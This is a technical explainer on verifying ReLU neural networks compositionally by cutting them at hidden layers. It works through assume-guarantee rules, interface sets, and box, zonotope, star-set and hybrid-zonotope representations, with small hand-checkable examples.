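# Verifying a neural network in pieces: cutting at hidden layers and specifying the activations between them

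## What does verifying a neural network involve, and why cut it into pieces?

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. A verifier reasons about the whole set at once, whereas testing runs the network on one input at a time and can't cover every input when they range over a continuum, as they usually do. Most verifiers treat the entire network and the property to be proved as one problem, which is called monolithic verification. Compositional verification instead divides the network at one or more hidden layers, specifies which values may occur at each division, and proves something about each piece separately.

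The properties people verify are much narrower than full correctness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can write down mathematically what recognising a cat means, so there is no complete specification to prove. People can write down partial requirements, such as that a small change to a picture should not change its label, or that a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

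### Networks and queries

Most work concerns feed-forward networks, in which data pass from input to output through a sequence of layers without loops. A three-layer network computes f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). Each layer takes the vector z from the previous layer, computes the weighted sums Wz + b, where W and b are fixed by training, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, v). A ReLU neuron with a positive input v is on and outputs v unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The values between input and output are called hidden activations. Verifying a network in pieces requires stating facts about these activations, which is difficult because they rarely have an agreed meaning.

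*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines a verification query by a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. Verifying the network means proving that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. The standard example is local robustness. For an image x₀ that the network correctly assigns to class c, X contains every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel, and Y contains every output vector whose largest entry is the one for c. A proof rules out misclassification of any image in X, but does not cover images outside X.

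Tools commonly search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If none exists, the search problem is unsatisfiable, so a verifier reports "unsat" when the property holds.

### An example to check by hand

The following network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

- x lies in [−1, 1]
- h1 = ReLU(x + 1)
- h2 = ReLU(1 − x)
- y = h1 + h2
- property to prove: y ≥ 1

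For x in this range, x + 1 and 1 − x both lie between 0 and 2, so neither ReLU changes its input. The output is therefore (x + 1) + (1 − x) = 2 for every x in the range, and the property holds with a margin.

Suppose a verifier tracks only a separate interval for each neuron. It computes that h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2] and concludes that y lies in [0, 4]. This interval is an over-approximation, a set that contains every value that can occur and possibly others. Here the others include values below 1, so the verifier cannot confirm the property and returns "unknown".

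The answer is unhelpful but not wrong, and the standard terms "sound" and "complete" distinguish these two faults. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it is sound, never returns "unknown", and never reports a violation that isn't there. Liu and colleagues found that all the methods in their survey were sound but that some gave up completeness for speed, as interval tracking does.

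Soundness in this sense is a property of an algorithm that works on exact real numbers, but computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who organise the field's annual competition, note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that even their reference run for checking counterexamples uses finite-precision arithmetic. The verdict on a case very close to the boundary of a property can depend on the numerical details.

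A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input interval contains both negative and positive values, so the interval doesn't determine whether the neuron is on or off. The example has no unstable neurons, but widening the input range to [−2, 2] makes both neurons unstable, since x + 1 and 1 − x then each range over [−1, 3]. The property still holds (y is still 2 in the middle and rises towards 3 at the ends), but the unstable neurons make it take more work to verify.

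### Two ways to verify the whole network

Exact encodings translate the network and the negated property into constraints and pass them to a solver. The weighted sums are linear equations, and the ReLUs are the hard part. Mixed-integer programming, which optimises over both continuous and whole-number variables, gives each unstable neuron a variable z that is 1 for on and 0 for off. In the widened example, write v for x + 1. The four constraints h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ v, h1 ≤ 3z and h1 ≤ v + 1 − z leave ReLU(v) as the only possible value of h1. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic, treat the same choice as an "or" between two linear cases. Either kind of solver gives a definite answer if it runs long enough. Letting z take fractional values turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, which is easier to solve but gives only a bound.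 *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes even the linear program as too computationally demanding to scale.

Bound propagation avoids the solver by replacing each unstable ReLU with a pair of straight lines that enclose it. If the input v lies in [l, u], then ReLU(v) lies above λv, for any slope λ between 0 and 1, and below u(v − l)/(u − l). The leading tools compose these lines backwards from the output to the input, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. In the widened example, using the same λ for both neurons gives y ≥ λ(x + 1) + λ(1 − x) = 2λ. A slope of 0 proves only that y ≥ 0, while a slope of 1 proves that y ≥ 2, so the verifier α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. If the best bound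 is still too weak to prove the property, the tool uses branch and bound. It divides the problem into cases, computes a tighter bound for each, and divides again any case it still can't prove. A GPU can process thousands of these cases together. Ladner and colleagues report that tools of this kind performed best in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

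The two families overlap. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats both modern SMT-based solvers and GPU tools as branch and bound, and α,β-CROWN itself uses a mixed-integer encoding on smaller networks.

### Where the cost comes from

A network with k unstable neurons has up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, and in the worst case a complete verifier has to check all of them. In the widened example, only three of the four combinations can occur, because both neurons are off only if x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1 at once. Good bounds let a verifier settle most combinations many at a time, but this isn't guaranteed, since the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit that result to the paper on Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier.

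One of the competition's benchmarks encodes random logical formulas as ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so the exponential worst case can occur even in a shallow network. Another, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. Even for six image classifiers trained with certification in mind, α,β-CROWN exceeded a 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of a total of 60,000 robustness queries, according to Ladner and colleagues.

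Memory use is a separate problem, and it does grow with depth. The backward pass needs the weights of every layer and matrices of coefficients for the enclosing lines. For d layers of h neurons each, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak at roughly (d + C)h² numbers, where C is the number of coefficient matrices the GPU holds at once. During branch and bound, tuned slopes dominate memory use instead, because the verifier stores them for the neurons in each layer, for each output condition and for each case in the batch. On a small digit classifier with about 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes filled about 1.5 gigabytes.

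Vorobyov and Ilyushin considered spreading the layers over several GPUs, with a consecutive group on each. They rejected the idea because a backward pass through all the layers would have to move full weight matrices between GPUs at every step. The proof still spans the whole network, regardless of how the hardware divides the storage.

The network size at which a monolithic verifier runs out of memory keeps changing, so the strength of the memory argument for cutting depends on the year. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) argued for cutting because two leading verifiers exhausted a 24-gigabyte GPU on deep networks. Since then, in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) have compiled the analysis in advance for a fixed architecture. They completed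 DeepPoly, a well-known bound-propagation method, on an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, which none of the DeepPoly implementations they compared could do. However, an analysis can finish without proving the property, and a single pass needs far less memory than branch and bound.

### Cutting the network

A cut divides the network's computation graph in two so that every path from input to output crosses it. The subnetwork before the cut is the prefix, and the subnetwork after it is the suffix. In the running example, the natural cut is just after the two ReLUs, so the prefix turns x into the pair (h1, h2) and the suffix adds the two numbers. An interface set is a set of hidden activation values at the cut that the prefix guarantees and the suffix assumes. If the prefix maps every allowed input into this set, and the suffix gives an acceptable output for every value in the set,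 then the whole network satisfies its property.

The idea comes from assume-guarantee reasoning about software. Duong and colleagues trace that reasoning to a 1985 proof technique by Stark and to four decades of work on proving large systems correct one component at a time.

Cutting a network into pieces can greatly reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check, because the counts for the pieces are added rather than multiplied. Suppose the prefix and the suffix have ten unstable neurons each. A single proof of the whole network faces up to 2²⁰ combinations of neuron states, a little over a million, whereas two separate proofs face at most 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048. Cutting also saves memory, because a backward pass that starts in the suffix stops at the cut, and the GPU needs to hold only one piece at a time.

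This arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes that the suffix still has only ten unstable neurons when its input is the interface set. A loose set can easily create more, and it can also make the proof fail. Every pair (h1, h2) that the running example produces satisfies h1 + h2 = 2, but the suffix is verified using only the interface set, without x. If that set records only that each value lies in [0, 2], the proof must also cover h1 = h2 = 0, and it fails even though the property is true. A monolithic verifier that keeps the dependence on x avoids this problem here, and a network this small would not need to be cut in practice.

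### Three operations called splitting

The literature uses "splitting" for at least three different operations. Duong and colleagues use it in one paper both for dividing a network into subnetworks, which is cutting in the sense above, and for the state splitting inside a verifier. A cut divides the computation by depth, so each piece contains only some of the layers, and the pieces depend on one another through the interface set.

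Splitting the input set leaves the network whole. One could divide [−1, 1] into [−1, 0] and [0, 1] and analyze the complete running example on each half. The smaller ranges give tighter bounds, and the two proofs are independent, though both must succeed. Splitting works best with few inputs, because the number of regions needed to cover a space finely grows exponentially with its dimension. Each region requires another analysis of the full network, so a faster analysis helps. In a test by Singh and colleagues, replacing an older analysis with their faster one under the same splitting procedure proved 68 properties that had previously timed out.

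Splitting a neuron also leaves the network whole and divides the proof into cases. In the widened example, a verifier might first handle the case x + 1 ≥ 0, where h1 = x + 1, and then the case x + 1 < 0, where h1 = 0. The ReLU is linear in each case and needs no enclosing lines. According to the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once. Either kind of splitting can also be used inside a single piece after a cut, where splitting the "input" of a suffix means dividing the interface set.

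"Cut" also has two meanings. In optimisation, and so in much of the work on branch and bound, a cut is a cutting plane, an extra linear inequality that tightens a relaxed problem without excluding any solution to the original problem. Zhou and colleagues derive such inequalities from cases the verifier has already closed. In the widened example, where the two neurons cannot both be off, a valid cutting plane would be z1 + z2 ≥ 1, with z1 and z2 as the on/off variables for h1 and h2. The verifier still works on the whole network after adding this inequality.

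## What must be proved about each piece for the whole network to be verified?

Each piece needs a proof that every allowed input produces an allowed output. In the running example, the proofs for the prefix and the suffix refer to the same interface set, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing that set.

### The triple and the sequential rule

In assume-guarantee reasoning, such a statement is a triple ⟨A, N, G⟩, where N is a network or a piece of one, A is a set of inputs to N (the assumption), and G is a set of outputs (the guarantee). The triple holds if N(z) lies in G for every z in A. An ordinary verification query, with allowed inputs X and acceptable outputs Y, is the triple ⟨X, N, Y⟩. A piece of a network is also a network, so an existing verifier can check triples about pieces too.

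Suppose a cut divides the network into a prefix N₁ and a suffix N₂. The whole network is then N₂∘N₁, which means running N₂ on the output of N₁. With I as the interface set, *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* uses this rule:

- from ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, N₂, G⟩, infer ⟨A, N₂∘N₁, G⟩.

To see why it is valid, take any x in A. The first triple guarantees that N₁(x) is in I. The second triple therefore applies to N₁(x) and guarantees that N₂(N₁(x)) is in G.

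For K pieces N₁, …, N_K, choose sets S₀, …, S_K with S₀ = X and S_K = Y. The K − 1 sets in between are the interface sets. Suppose that ⟨S_{k−1}, N_k, S_k⟩ holds for every k from 1 to K. Take any x in X, let z₀ = x, and let z_k = N_k(z_{k−1}) be the value after piece k. Induction shows that every z_k lies in S_k:

- Base case: z₀ = x lies in X, which is S₀.
- Induction step: if z_{k−1} lies in S_{k−1}, the triple for piece k puts z_k in S_k.

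At k = K this puts z_K, the output of the whole network, in Y. Since x was arbitrary, the network satisfies its property.

The argument assumes that piece k receives only z_{k−1}. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which carry an early value past several layers and add it back later. If the output of the running example were h1 + h2 + x, a cut through h1 and h2 alone would not give a valid suffix. The cut would also have to include x, and the interface set would contain triples (h1, h2, x).

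The guarantee of one piece only has to be a subset of the assumption of the next, which helps when two tools describe sets differently. But the suffix proof doesn't cover activations even slightly outside I, and rounding in the deployed network can produce them. One remedy is to enlarge I by a bound on the prefix's rounding error before verifying the suffix. The suffix proof must also account for the suffix's own rounding error.

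### Why a chain needs no circular reasoning

Data flow one way, so the prefix obligation depends only on the allowed inputs and I, not on the suffix. Once the interface sets are fixed, the K proofs can run in any order or at the same time.

Verifying a system in pieces is harder when the system has feedback. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes rules for components that rely on each other, where each one's guarantee is the other's assumption. "A meets its guarantee if B does" and "B meets its guarantee if A does" are both true when neither does, so these rules need an extra induction, for instance over time, to be sound. A typical case is a neural controller in a loop with its environment. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis)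 handles this case with an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system can never leave once it is inside. A feed-forward network has no loop, so the induction over its K pieces above is enough.

Păsăreanu and her co-authors also keep the network whole and put their contracts between it and the rest of the system. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. One contract requires the brakes and the vehicle to bring the speed to zero in time if the perception network outputs "red". The other requires the network to give every image within a certain distance of a known example the same label as that example. An engineer can read the label passed across this boundary. Nobody can write down in the same way what neuron 57 of a hidden layer should output, so the interface set for a cut inside the network has to come from computation or from data.

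### Which interface sets work

Two exact sets determine whether a given I works. The image is the set of activations that the prefix really produces, {N₁(x) : x in X}. The safe preimage is the set of activations from which the suffix gives an acceptable output, {h : N₂(h) in Y}. The prefix triple says that the image is a subset of I. The suffix triple says that I is a subset of the safe preimage. So I works exactly when

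image ⊆ I ⊆ safe preimage.

In the running example, (h1, h2) = (x + 1, 1 − x), so the image for x from −1 to 1 is the straight segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0). The suffix adds the two numbers and the property is y ≥ 1, so the safe preimage is the half-plane h1 + h2 ≥ 1. Every point on the segment has sum 2, so many sets contain the segment and lie inside the safe preimage, such as the half-plane h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5. The box [0, 2] × [0, 2] fails, as before, because it contains a triangle of points near (0, 0) whose coordinates sum to less than 1.

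Enlarging I makes the prefix triple easier to satisfy and the suffix triple harder. If the property is true, a suitable I always exists, because every activation in the image leads to an acceptable output and the image itself can serve as I. Conversely, if some I satisfies both triples, the sequential rule proves the property. This holds for every cut, so in principle cutting a network never makes a true property unprovable.

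In practice a tool picks I from some family of shapes, which may contain no suitable set. Any box that contains both (0, 2) and (2, 0) also contains (0, 0), so no single box works in the example, however accurately the tool computes it. Two boxes do work if the input range is split at 0. For x in [−1, 0], h1 lies in [0, 1] and h2 in [1, 2], so the sum is at least 1, and the other half is symmetrical. If the property were y ≥ 2, which is also true, no finite number of boxes would be enough, because at least one would have to contain two different points of the segment, and its lower-left corner would have a sum below 2. The single linear inequality h1 + h2 ≥ 2 would be enough to prove that property.

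Logicians call a set that satisfies both inclusions an interpolant. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) use on/off patterns of hidden neurons as interpolants.

### The two extreme choices

The smallest set of activations that works at the cut is the image of the input set under the first piece, and the largest is the preimage of the safe outputs under the second. Choosing either one makes half of the proof trivial, but the other half is then the original problem.

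If I is the image, the prefix triple is true by definition, and the suffix triple means that every activation that occurs leads to an acceptable output, which is the original property. If I is the safe preimage, the suffix triple is true by definition, and the prefix triple means that no allowed input leads to a bad output. The running example shows this, since the prefix triple for h1 + h2 ≥ 1 is "ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 − x) ≥ 1 for every x in [−1, 1]".

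The set can also be hard to compute, because the image of a ReLU prefix can have a separate piece for each combination of on and off neurons. In the running example the image is one segment, but widening the input range to [−2, 2] gives three: the old segment, one from (0, 2) to (0, 3), and one from (2, 0) to (3, 0). For realistic networks, *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* treats the exact region as infeasible to compute and uses over-approximations.

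The same problem arises when working backwards from the output. Gopinath and colleagues describe the inputs that satisfy an output property as a union of convex regions. Computing the whole union may take too much computation, they note, but they show that some of the regions are useful on their own. If we treat the suffix as a network, such a partial collection is a subset of the safe preimage, so the suffix triple holds for it. The collection may not contain the image, however, so that must be checked separately.

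Neither the image of a prefix nor the safe preimage of a suffix is easy to compute in general, as the competition benchmark built from logical formulas shows. Each formula is a list of conditions on yes/no variables, and deciding whether one has a solution is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. As Ladner and colleagues describe the encoding, each network has two outputs, and its formula has a solution exactly when some input with entries between 0 and 1 makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. If such a network is the prefix, a description of its image that made it easy to check for such an output would also make it easy to solve the formula. If the network is instead the suffix, behind a prefix that passes its input through unchanged, and all other outputs count as acceptable, then the formula has no solution exactly when the safe preimage contains every point with entries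 between 0 and 1.

Either extreme can be easy to compute, depending on where the cut is. The suffix in the running example is a single linear layer, so substituting y = h1 + h2 into y ≥ 1 gives the safe preimage immediately. But this is only because the prefix contains all the ReLUs, and so all the difficulty. A cut saves effort when there is a set strictly between the extremes that is simple to describe and leaves both remaining proofs easier than the original one.

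### What a failed proof means

Suppose the proposed box restricts h1 and h2 to [0, 1.5]. A verifier refutes the prefix triple with x = 1, which produces (2, 0). This shows that the box is too small and any correct interface set must contain (2, 0). It does not show that the network is wrong, since the output at x = 1 is 2. Because x = 1 is a real input, running it through the suffix as well is a quick way to look for a violation.

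A refuted suffix triple is harder to interpret. With the box [0, 2] × [0, 2], the verifier might return (0, 0), where the suffix outputs 0. No input produces this point, because x would have to be both at most −1 and at least 1. The point is a spurious hidden-layer counterexample, and it shows only that the box is too large.

If the property is instead y ≥ 3, which is false, the verifier might return (1, 1). The input x = 0 produces this point, and running the whole network on x = 0 gives y = 2, so the property is refuted. But the verifier might return (0, 0) again, which is still spurious even though the property is now false. Ruling out one hidden point therefore does not show whether the property holds. Deciding whether any allowed input produces a given point is also itself a query about the prefix, which may take a lot of computation.

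A verifier may also return "unknown", which doesn't show that I is a bad choice. For example, the half-plane h1 + h2 ≥ 1 works as I, but interval tracking can't rule out a sum of 0, so it fails to prove the prefix triple. This case needs a more precise analysis of the prefix, and changing I would be a mistake.

CoVeNN, the tool presented in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, reports only "unsat" or "unknown", never a violation. It always stops because it limits the rounds of tightening its sets, but it isn't complete. Its evaluation used 140 robustness problems, 42 of which no verifier in the study solved. Each of those 42 properties may be false, or true but too hard to prove, and an "unknown" result doesn't show which.

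A refutation needs an actual input. In the competition, tools must submit that input, and the organisers run it through the network to check the output. A tool that had found only the point (0, 0) would have no input to submit. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the input also had to satisfy the original constraints exactly, whereas earlier editions allowed a small tolerance. With a tolerance, one tool could prove a property while another refuted it using an input slightly outside the allowed set, and both answers could count as correct.

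If the suffix triple holds but the prefix triple doesn't, the network is still correct on every allowed input whose activations fall in I. For a similar situation, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest run-time guards that detect inputs outside the verified regions and trigger a fail-safe action. One could put such a guard at the cut to check whether the activations fall in I. If I is a box, this check would take only two comparisons per neuron.

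### Stating the obligations in VNN-LIB 2.0

Verifiers read queries written in a common language, VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so a query could not mention a hidden neuron. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, December 2025) lists hidden layers and multiple networks among the new features.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a `declare-hidden` line, which names an intermediate value in the network file so that the query can constrain it like an input or an output. The feature is motivated by encoder-decoder networks and attention mechanisms, but it also suits the prefix triple well. For the running example, one declares h1 and h2 as hidden values and asks for an x in [−1, 1] with h1 + h2 < 1. An "unsat" answer proves the triple for the half-plane, and the prefix doesn't have to be saved as a separate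 file.

The suffix triple can't be stated this way. In the semantics that Roy and colleagues define, a solver chooses values only for the inputs, and the hidden values follow from them. Suppose a query on the whole example network requires h1 and h2 in [0, 2] and y < 1, with x unconstrained. The correct answer is "unsat" because no x meets these constraints, yet the suffix triple for that box is false at h1 = h2 = 0. Together with the prefix triple, the "unsat" answer still proves the property, but the solver has to reason about the prefix to find it, so the cut doesn't reduce the solver's work.

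The remedy is to save the suffix as its own network, with the hidden activations as its declared input, so that a query can let them range freely over I. Version 2.0 also allows both triples in one query, by declaring the prefix and the suffix as two networks. The query is to find either an x in X that the prefix maps outside I or an h in I that the suffix maps outside Y, so it is unsatisfiable exactly when both triples hold. If the query instead requires the prefix's output to equal the suffix's input, it describes the whole network again and the solver has to solve the monolithic problem.

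Solvers don't have to support all of this. The standard lets a tool report that it doesn't support hidden values or multiple networks. In the 2026 competition, every main-track benchmark came in both versions of the language, and tools went back to version 1.0 when they didn't recognise a construct. The most portable way to check a cut is therefore still to use two separate files and two ordinary queries.

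## Which kinds of set can describe a hidden layer, and what does each cost?

A tool has to represent the interface set in a particular form, which limits the sets it can describe. The main choices are boxes, zonotopes, polytopes and hybrid zonotopes. They differ in how a layer's weighted sums (the affine step) and ReLUs transform them, in how much storage they need, and in how hard it is to test whether one set contains another.

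A tool needs the containment test when the interface set I comes from outside the current analysis, such as from an earlier proof. It must then show that its over-approximation of the image lies inside I. If the tool instead uses that over-approximation as I, the prefix triple holds automatically.

### Boxes

A box gives each neuron its own interval, so a layer of n neurons needs 2n numbers. For the affine step Wz + b, Liu and colleagues give the new lower bounds as W⁺l + W⁻u + b. Here l and u are the old lower and upper bounds, W⁺ keeps only the positive weights, and W⁻ keeps only the negative ones. Swapping l and u gives the new upper bounds. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so the verifier applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. For example, [−1, 1] becomes [0, 1], which is exactly the range of outputs.

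Testing whether a set lies inside a box requires only the smallest and largest value of each neuron over that set. If the set is also a box, the test takes 2n comparisons for a layer of n neurons.

A box loses any relation between neurons, so no single box works in the running example, where even the smallest one gives y in [0, 4]. Albarghouthi gives a simpler example, a network that computes x + (−x). The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval tracking gives [−1, 1].

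### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of points c + α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m, where c is the centre, g₁, …, g_m are generator vectors, and each multiplier αᵢ ranges over [−1, 1]. Neurons that depend on the same multiplier vary together. In the running example, using the input as the multiplier t gives the zonotope (1, 1) + t(1, −1), which is exactly the image. The suffix computes (1 + t) + (1 − t), so t cancels and y = 2.

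The affine step is exact: the centre becomes Wc + b and each generator gᵢ becomes Wgᵢ. A ReLU that is certainly on leaves its neuron's entries unchanged, and one that is certainly off sets them to zero. For an unstable neuron with input v in [l, u], the usual rule replaces ReLU(v) with

λv + μ + μα′, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here α′ is a new multiplier, so each unstable neuron adds one generator. The rule is sound because the difference ReLU(v) − λv is 0 at v = 0 and rises to 2μ at both ends of the interval. It therefore lies in [0, 2μ], which is the range of μ + μα′.

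For the interval [−1, 1], λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/4. If the input is v = α₁, the output is 0.25 + 0.5α₁ + 0.25α₂, which ranges over [−0.5, 1]. A ReLU can't output a negative number, and the box gave the exact range [0, 1], so a zonotope isn't always tighter than a box. Albarghouthi calls the two enclosures incomparable. On a plot of output against input, the zonotope is a parallelogram of area 1 and the box is a rectangle of area 2, but part of the parallelogram lies below zero, outside the rectangle. With the offset adjusted, setting the slope λ to 0 gives the box rule, and slopes between 0 and 1/2 are also sound. A tool can also keep both enclosures, because every activation that occurs lies in their intersection, but the intersection is generally not a zonotope.

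The widened example, with x in [−2, 2], shows why the relations are usually worth the trouble. Both ReLU inputs range over [−1, 3], so λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375. Writing x = 2α₁, the rule gives

- h1 = 1.125 + 1.5α₁ + 0.375α₂
- h2 = 1.125 − 1.5α₁ + 0.375α₃

On its own, h1 ranges over [−0.75, 3], which is looser than the box's [0, 3]. But α₁ cancels in the sum, so y lies in [1.5, 3] and the property y ≥ 1 holds. The box gives y in [0, 6].

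For a layer of n neurons, a zonotope with m generators takes n(m + 1) numbers to store. With 10,000 neurons and 5,000 generators, that is about 50 million numbers, compared with 20,000 for a box. Albarghouthi notes that tools therefore remove some generators during the analysis, which makes it faster but less precise.

### Testing whether a zonotope contains another set

A linear program can test whether a point lies in a zonotope by looking for suitable multipliers. Testing whether one zonotope lies in another is much harder. Kulmburg and Althoff proved in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* that this problem is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, and it remains hard even if the inner set is a cube. A tool that has bounded the prefix's outputs with a box therefore has, in general, no fast and exact way to check that the box lies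 inside a zonotope interface set.

Kulmburg and Althoff also give exact algorithms that take polynomial time when the dimension, or the number of generators of either zonotope, is fixed, but these are little help for a wide hidden layer. Converting the outer zonotope to inequalities first is also impractical, because a zonotope with m generators in n dimensions can have 2·C(m, n − 1) facets, where C(m, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 generators from m. With only 20 generators in 10 dimensions, that is up to 335,920 facets.

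In *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019), Sadraddini and Tedrake proposed a test that takes less computation. Suppose the two zonotopes have the same centre, and let the columns of matrices G and H be the generators of the inner and outer zonotopes, respectively. The test is to find a matrix X such that HX = G and the absolute values in each row of X sum to at most 1. If X exists, any point Gα in the inner zonotope equals H(Xα), and every entry of Xα lies in [−1, 1], so the point is also in the outer zonotope. Finding X is a linear program. If the centres differ, their difference is added as one more generator of the inner zonotope.

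If no such X exists, the inner zonotope may still be contained. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024) showed in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* that the test can overestimate how much the outer zonotope must grow to contain the inner one by a factor of at most √m, where m is the number of inner generators. With 100 generators, that factor is 10, though they describe the test as much more accurate in practice. The test is exact when the outer set is a parallelotope, which has as many independent generators as dimensions, such as a box with non-zero side lengths.

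Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues improved the guarantee to a factor of order √(d/log d), where d is the dimension, regardless of the number of generators, in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026). To their knowledge, this is the best factor of any polynomial-time method. Their algorithm samples points of the inner zonotope and checks whether each lies in the outer set. A point outside the outer set disproves containment, but a positive answer applies only to an enlarged copy of the outer set and has a small chance of being wrong. The linear program is more useful for a proof because its positive answers are certain.

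Checking that a zonotope lies inside an outer set is easy if the outer set is a short list of inequalities. The largest value of a·h over a zonotope is a·c + |a·g₁| + … + |a·g_m|, so checking each inequality a·h ≤ b takes one pass over the generators.

### Polytopes and star sets

A polytope is a bounded set defined by linear inequalities Ch ≤ d. Unlike a zonotope, it doesn't have to be symmetric about a centre, and adding inequalities can make it fit any convex set more closely. Storing k inequalities in n dimensions takes k(n + 1) numbers. Listing the corners instead quickly becomes impractical as n grows, because a box has 2n inequalities but 2ⁿ corners.

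Affine steps are hard to apply to a set described by inequalities. If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the tool must eliminate the old variables to find the inequalities on the new ones, and the number of inequalities can grow rapidly. A star set avoids this by keeping the inequalities on the multipliers α. It consists of the points c + Vα for every α that satisfies Cα ≤ d, where the columns of V are the generators. An affine step changes only c and V. A zonotope is the special case in which the inequalities restrict each multiplier to [−1, 1].

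Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, used star sets whose centre and generators are images, and gave two ways to handle a ReLU. The exact method splits the set in two at each unstable neuron, which can produce up to 2ᴺ sets for a layer of N neurons. (An activation pattern picks out one of these pieces.) The approximate method keeps a single set and adds a new variable β for each unstable neuron, with three constraints:

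- β ≥ 0
- β ≥ v
- β ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

These constraints enclose the ReLU in a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains its graph. For [−1, 1], the triangle has area 0.5 and lies inside both the rectangle and the parallelogram. In the widened example, the second constraint gives h1 + h2 ≥ (x + 1) + (1 − x) = 2, and the third gives h1 + h2 ≤ 3(x + 2)/4 + 3(2 − x)/4 = 3. The star set therefore bounds y within [2, 3], which is the exact range.

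Finding the range of one neuron now takes two linear programs, whereas a box gives the range directly and a zonotope only requires adding up absolute values. Tran and colleagues estimate that finding every range in a layer of 224 × 224 × 32 values would take about 10 hours at 0.01 seconds per program. Their tool, NNV, first makes quick estimates of the ranges, then solves linear programs only for neurons that might be unstable. The ReLU and max-pooling layers still took up most of the running time on VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier.

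Tran and colleagues compared their approximate star-set method with a zonotope method and with DeepPoly on three digit classifiers, using 100 images in which an attacker could darken the bright pixels. With the medium-sized network and the largest perturbation, star sets proved 88 images robust and DeepPoly proved 38. The zonotope method proved none in any of the tests. In one case on the small network, it took 93 seconds, against 0.74 for star sets and 0.3 for DeepPoly. Tran and colleagues attribute its slowness to the many variables it adds. They re-implemented both the zonotope method and DeepPoly in NNV, so these times may be a poor guide to the speed of the original tools.

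Tran and colleagues also concluded that every method they knew of, including their own, handles large networks only when the input set is small. In their VGG tests, the images varied only slightly and along a single direction. This limit could be a problem for compositional verification, because the interface set is the suffix's input set and can extend in as many directions as the layer has neurons.

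How hard it is to check containment depends on the form of the outer set. If the outer set is given by a list of inequalities and the inner set is a polytope or star set, one linear program per inequality is enough. If the outer set is a polytope given by its corners and the inner one is a polytope given by inequalities, the problem is co-NP-complete, a result that *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* credits to Freund and Orlin. Checking containment in a star set is at least as hard as checking containment in a zonotope, since every zonotope is a star set.

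### Hybrid zonotopes

Boxes, zonotopes and polytopes are convex, so they contain the whole segment between any two of their points. In the widened example, the image is three segments joined at their ends. Any convex set that contains all three also contains (1.2, 1.2), which no input produces. If a suffix gave an unacceptable output there, verification with any single convex interface set would fail.

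A hybrid zonotope can describe such an image exactly. It has ordinary multipliers, which range over [−1, 1], and binary multipliers, which are either −1 or 1, and linear equations can link the two kinds. For example, with one ordinary multiplier α, one binary multiplier β and no equations, 2β + α describes two separate intervals, [−3, −1] for β = −1 and [1, 3] for β = 1. With p binary multipliers, the set can have up to 2ᵖ convex pieces.

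An affine step transforms the centre and generators of a hybrid zonotope, as it does for an ordinary zonotope. The graph of an unstable ReLU has two line segments, one for off and one for on, and a binary multiplier selects between them, so no over-approximation is needed. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, note that the size of the description grows in proportion to the number of neurons, although the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

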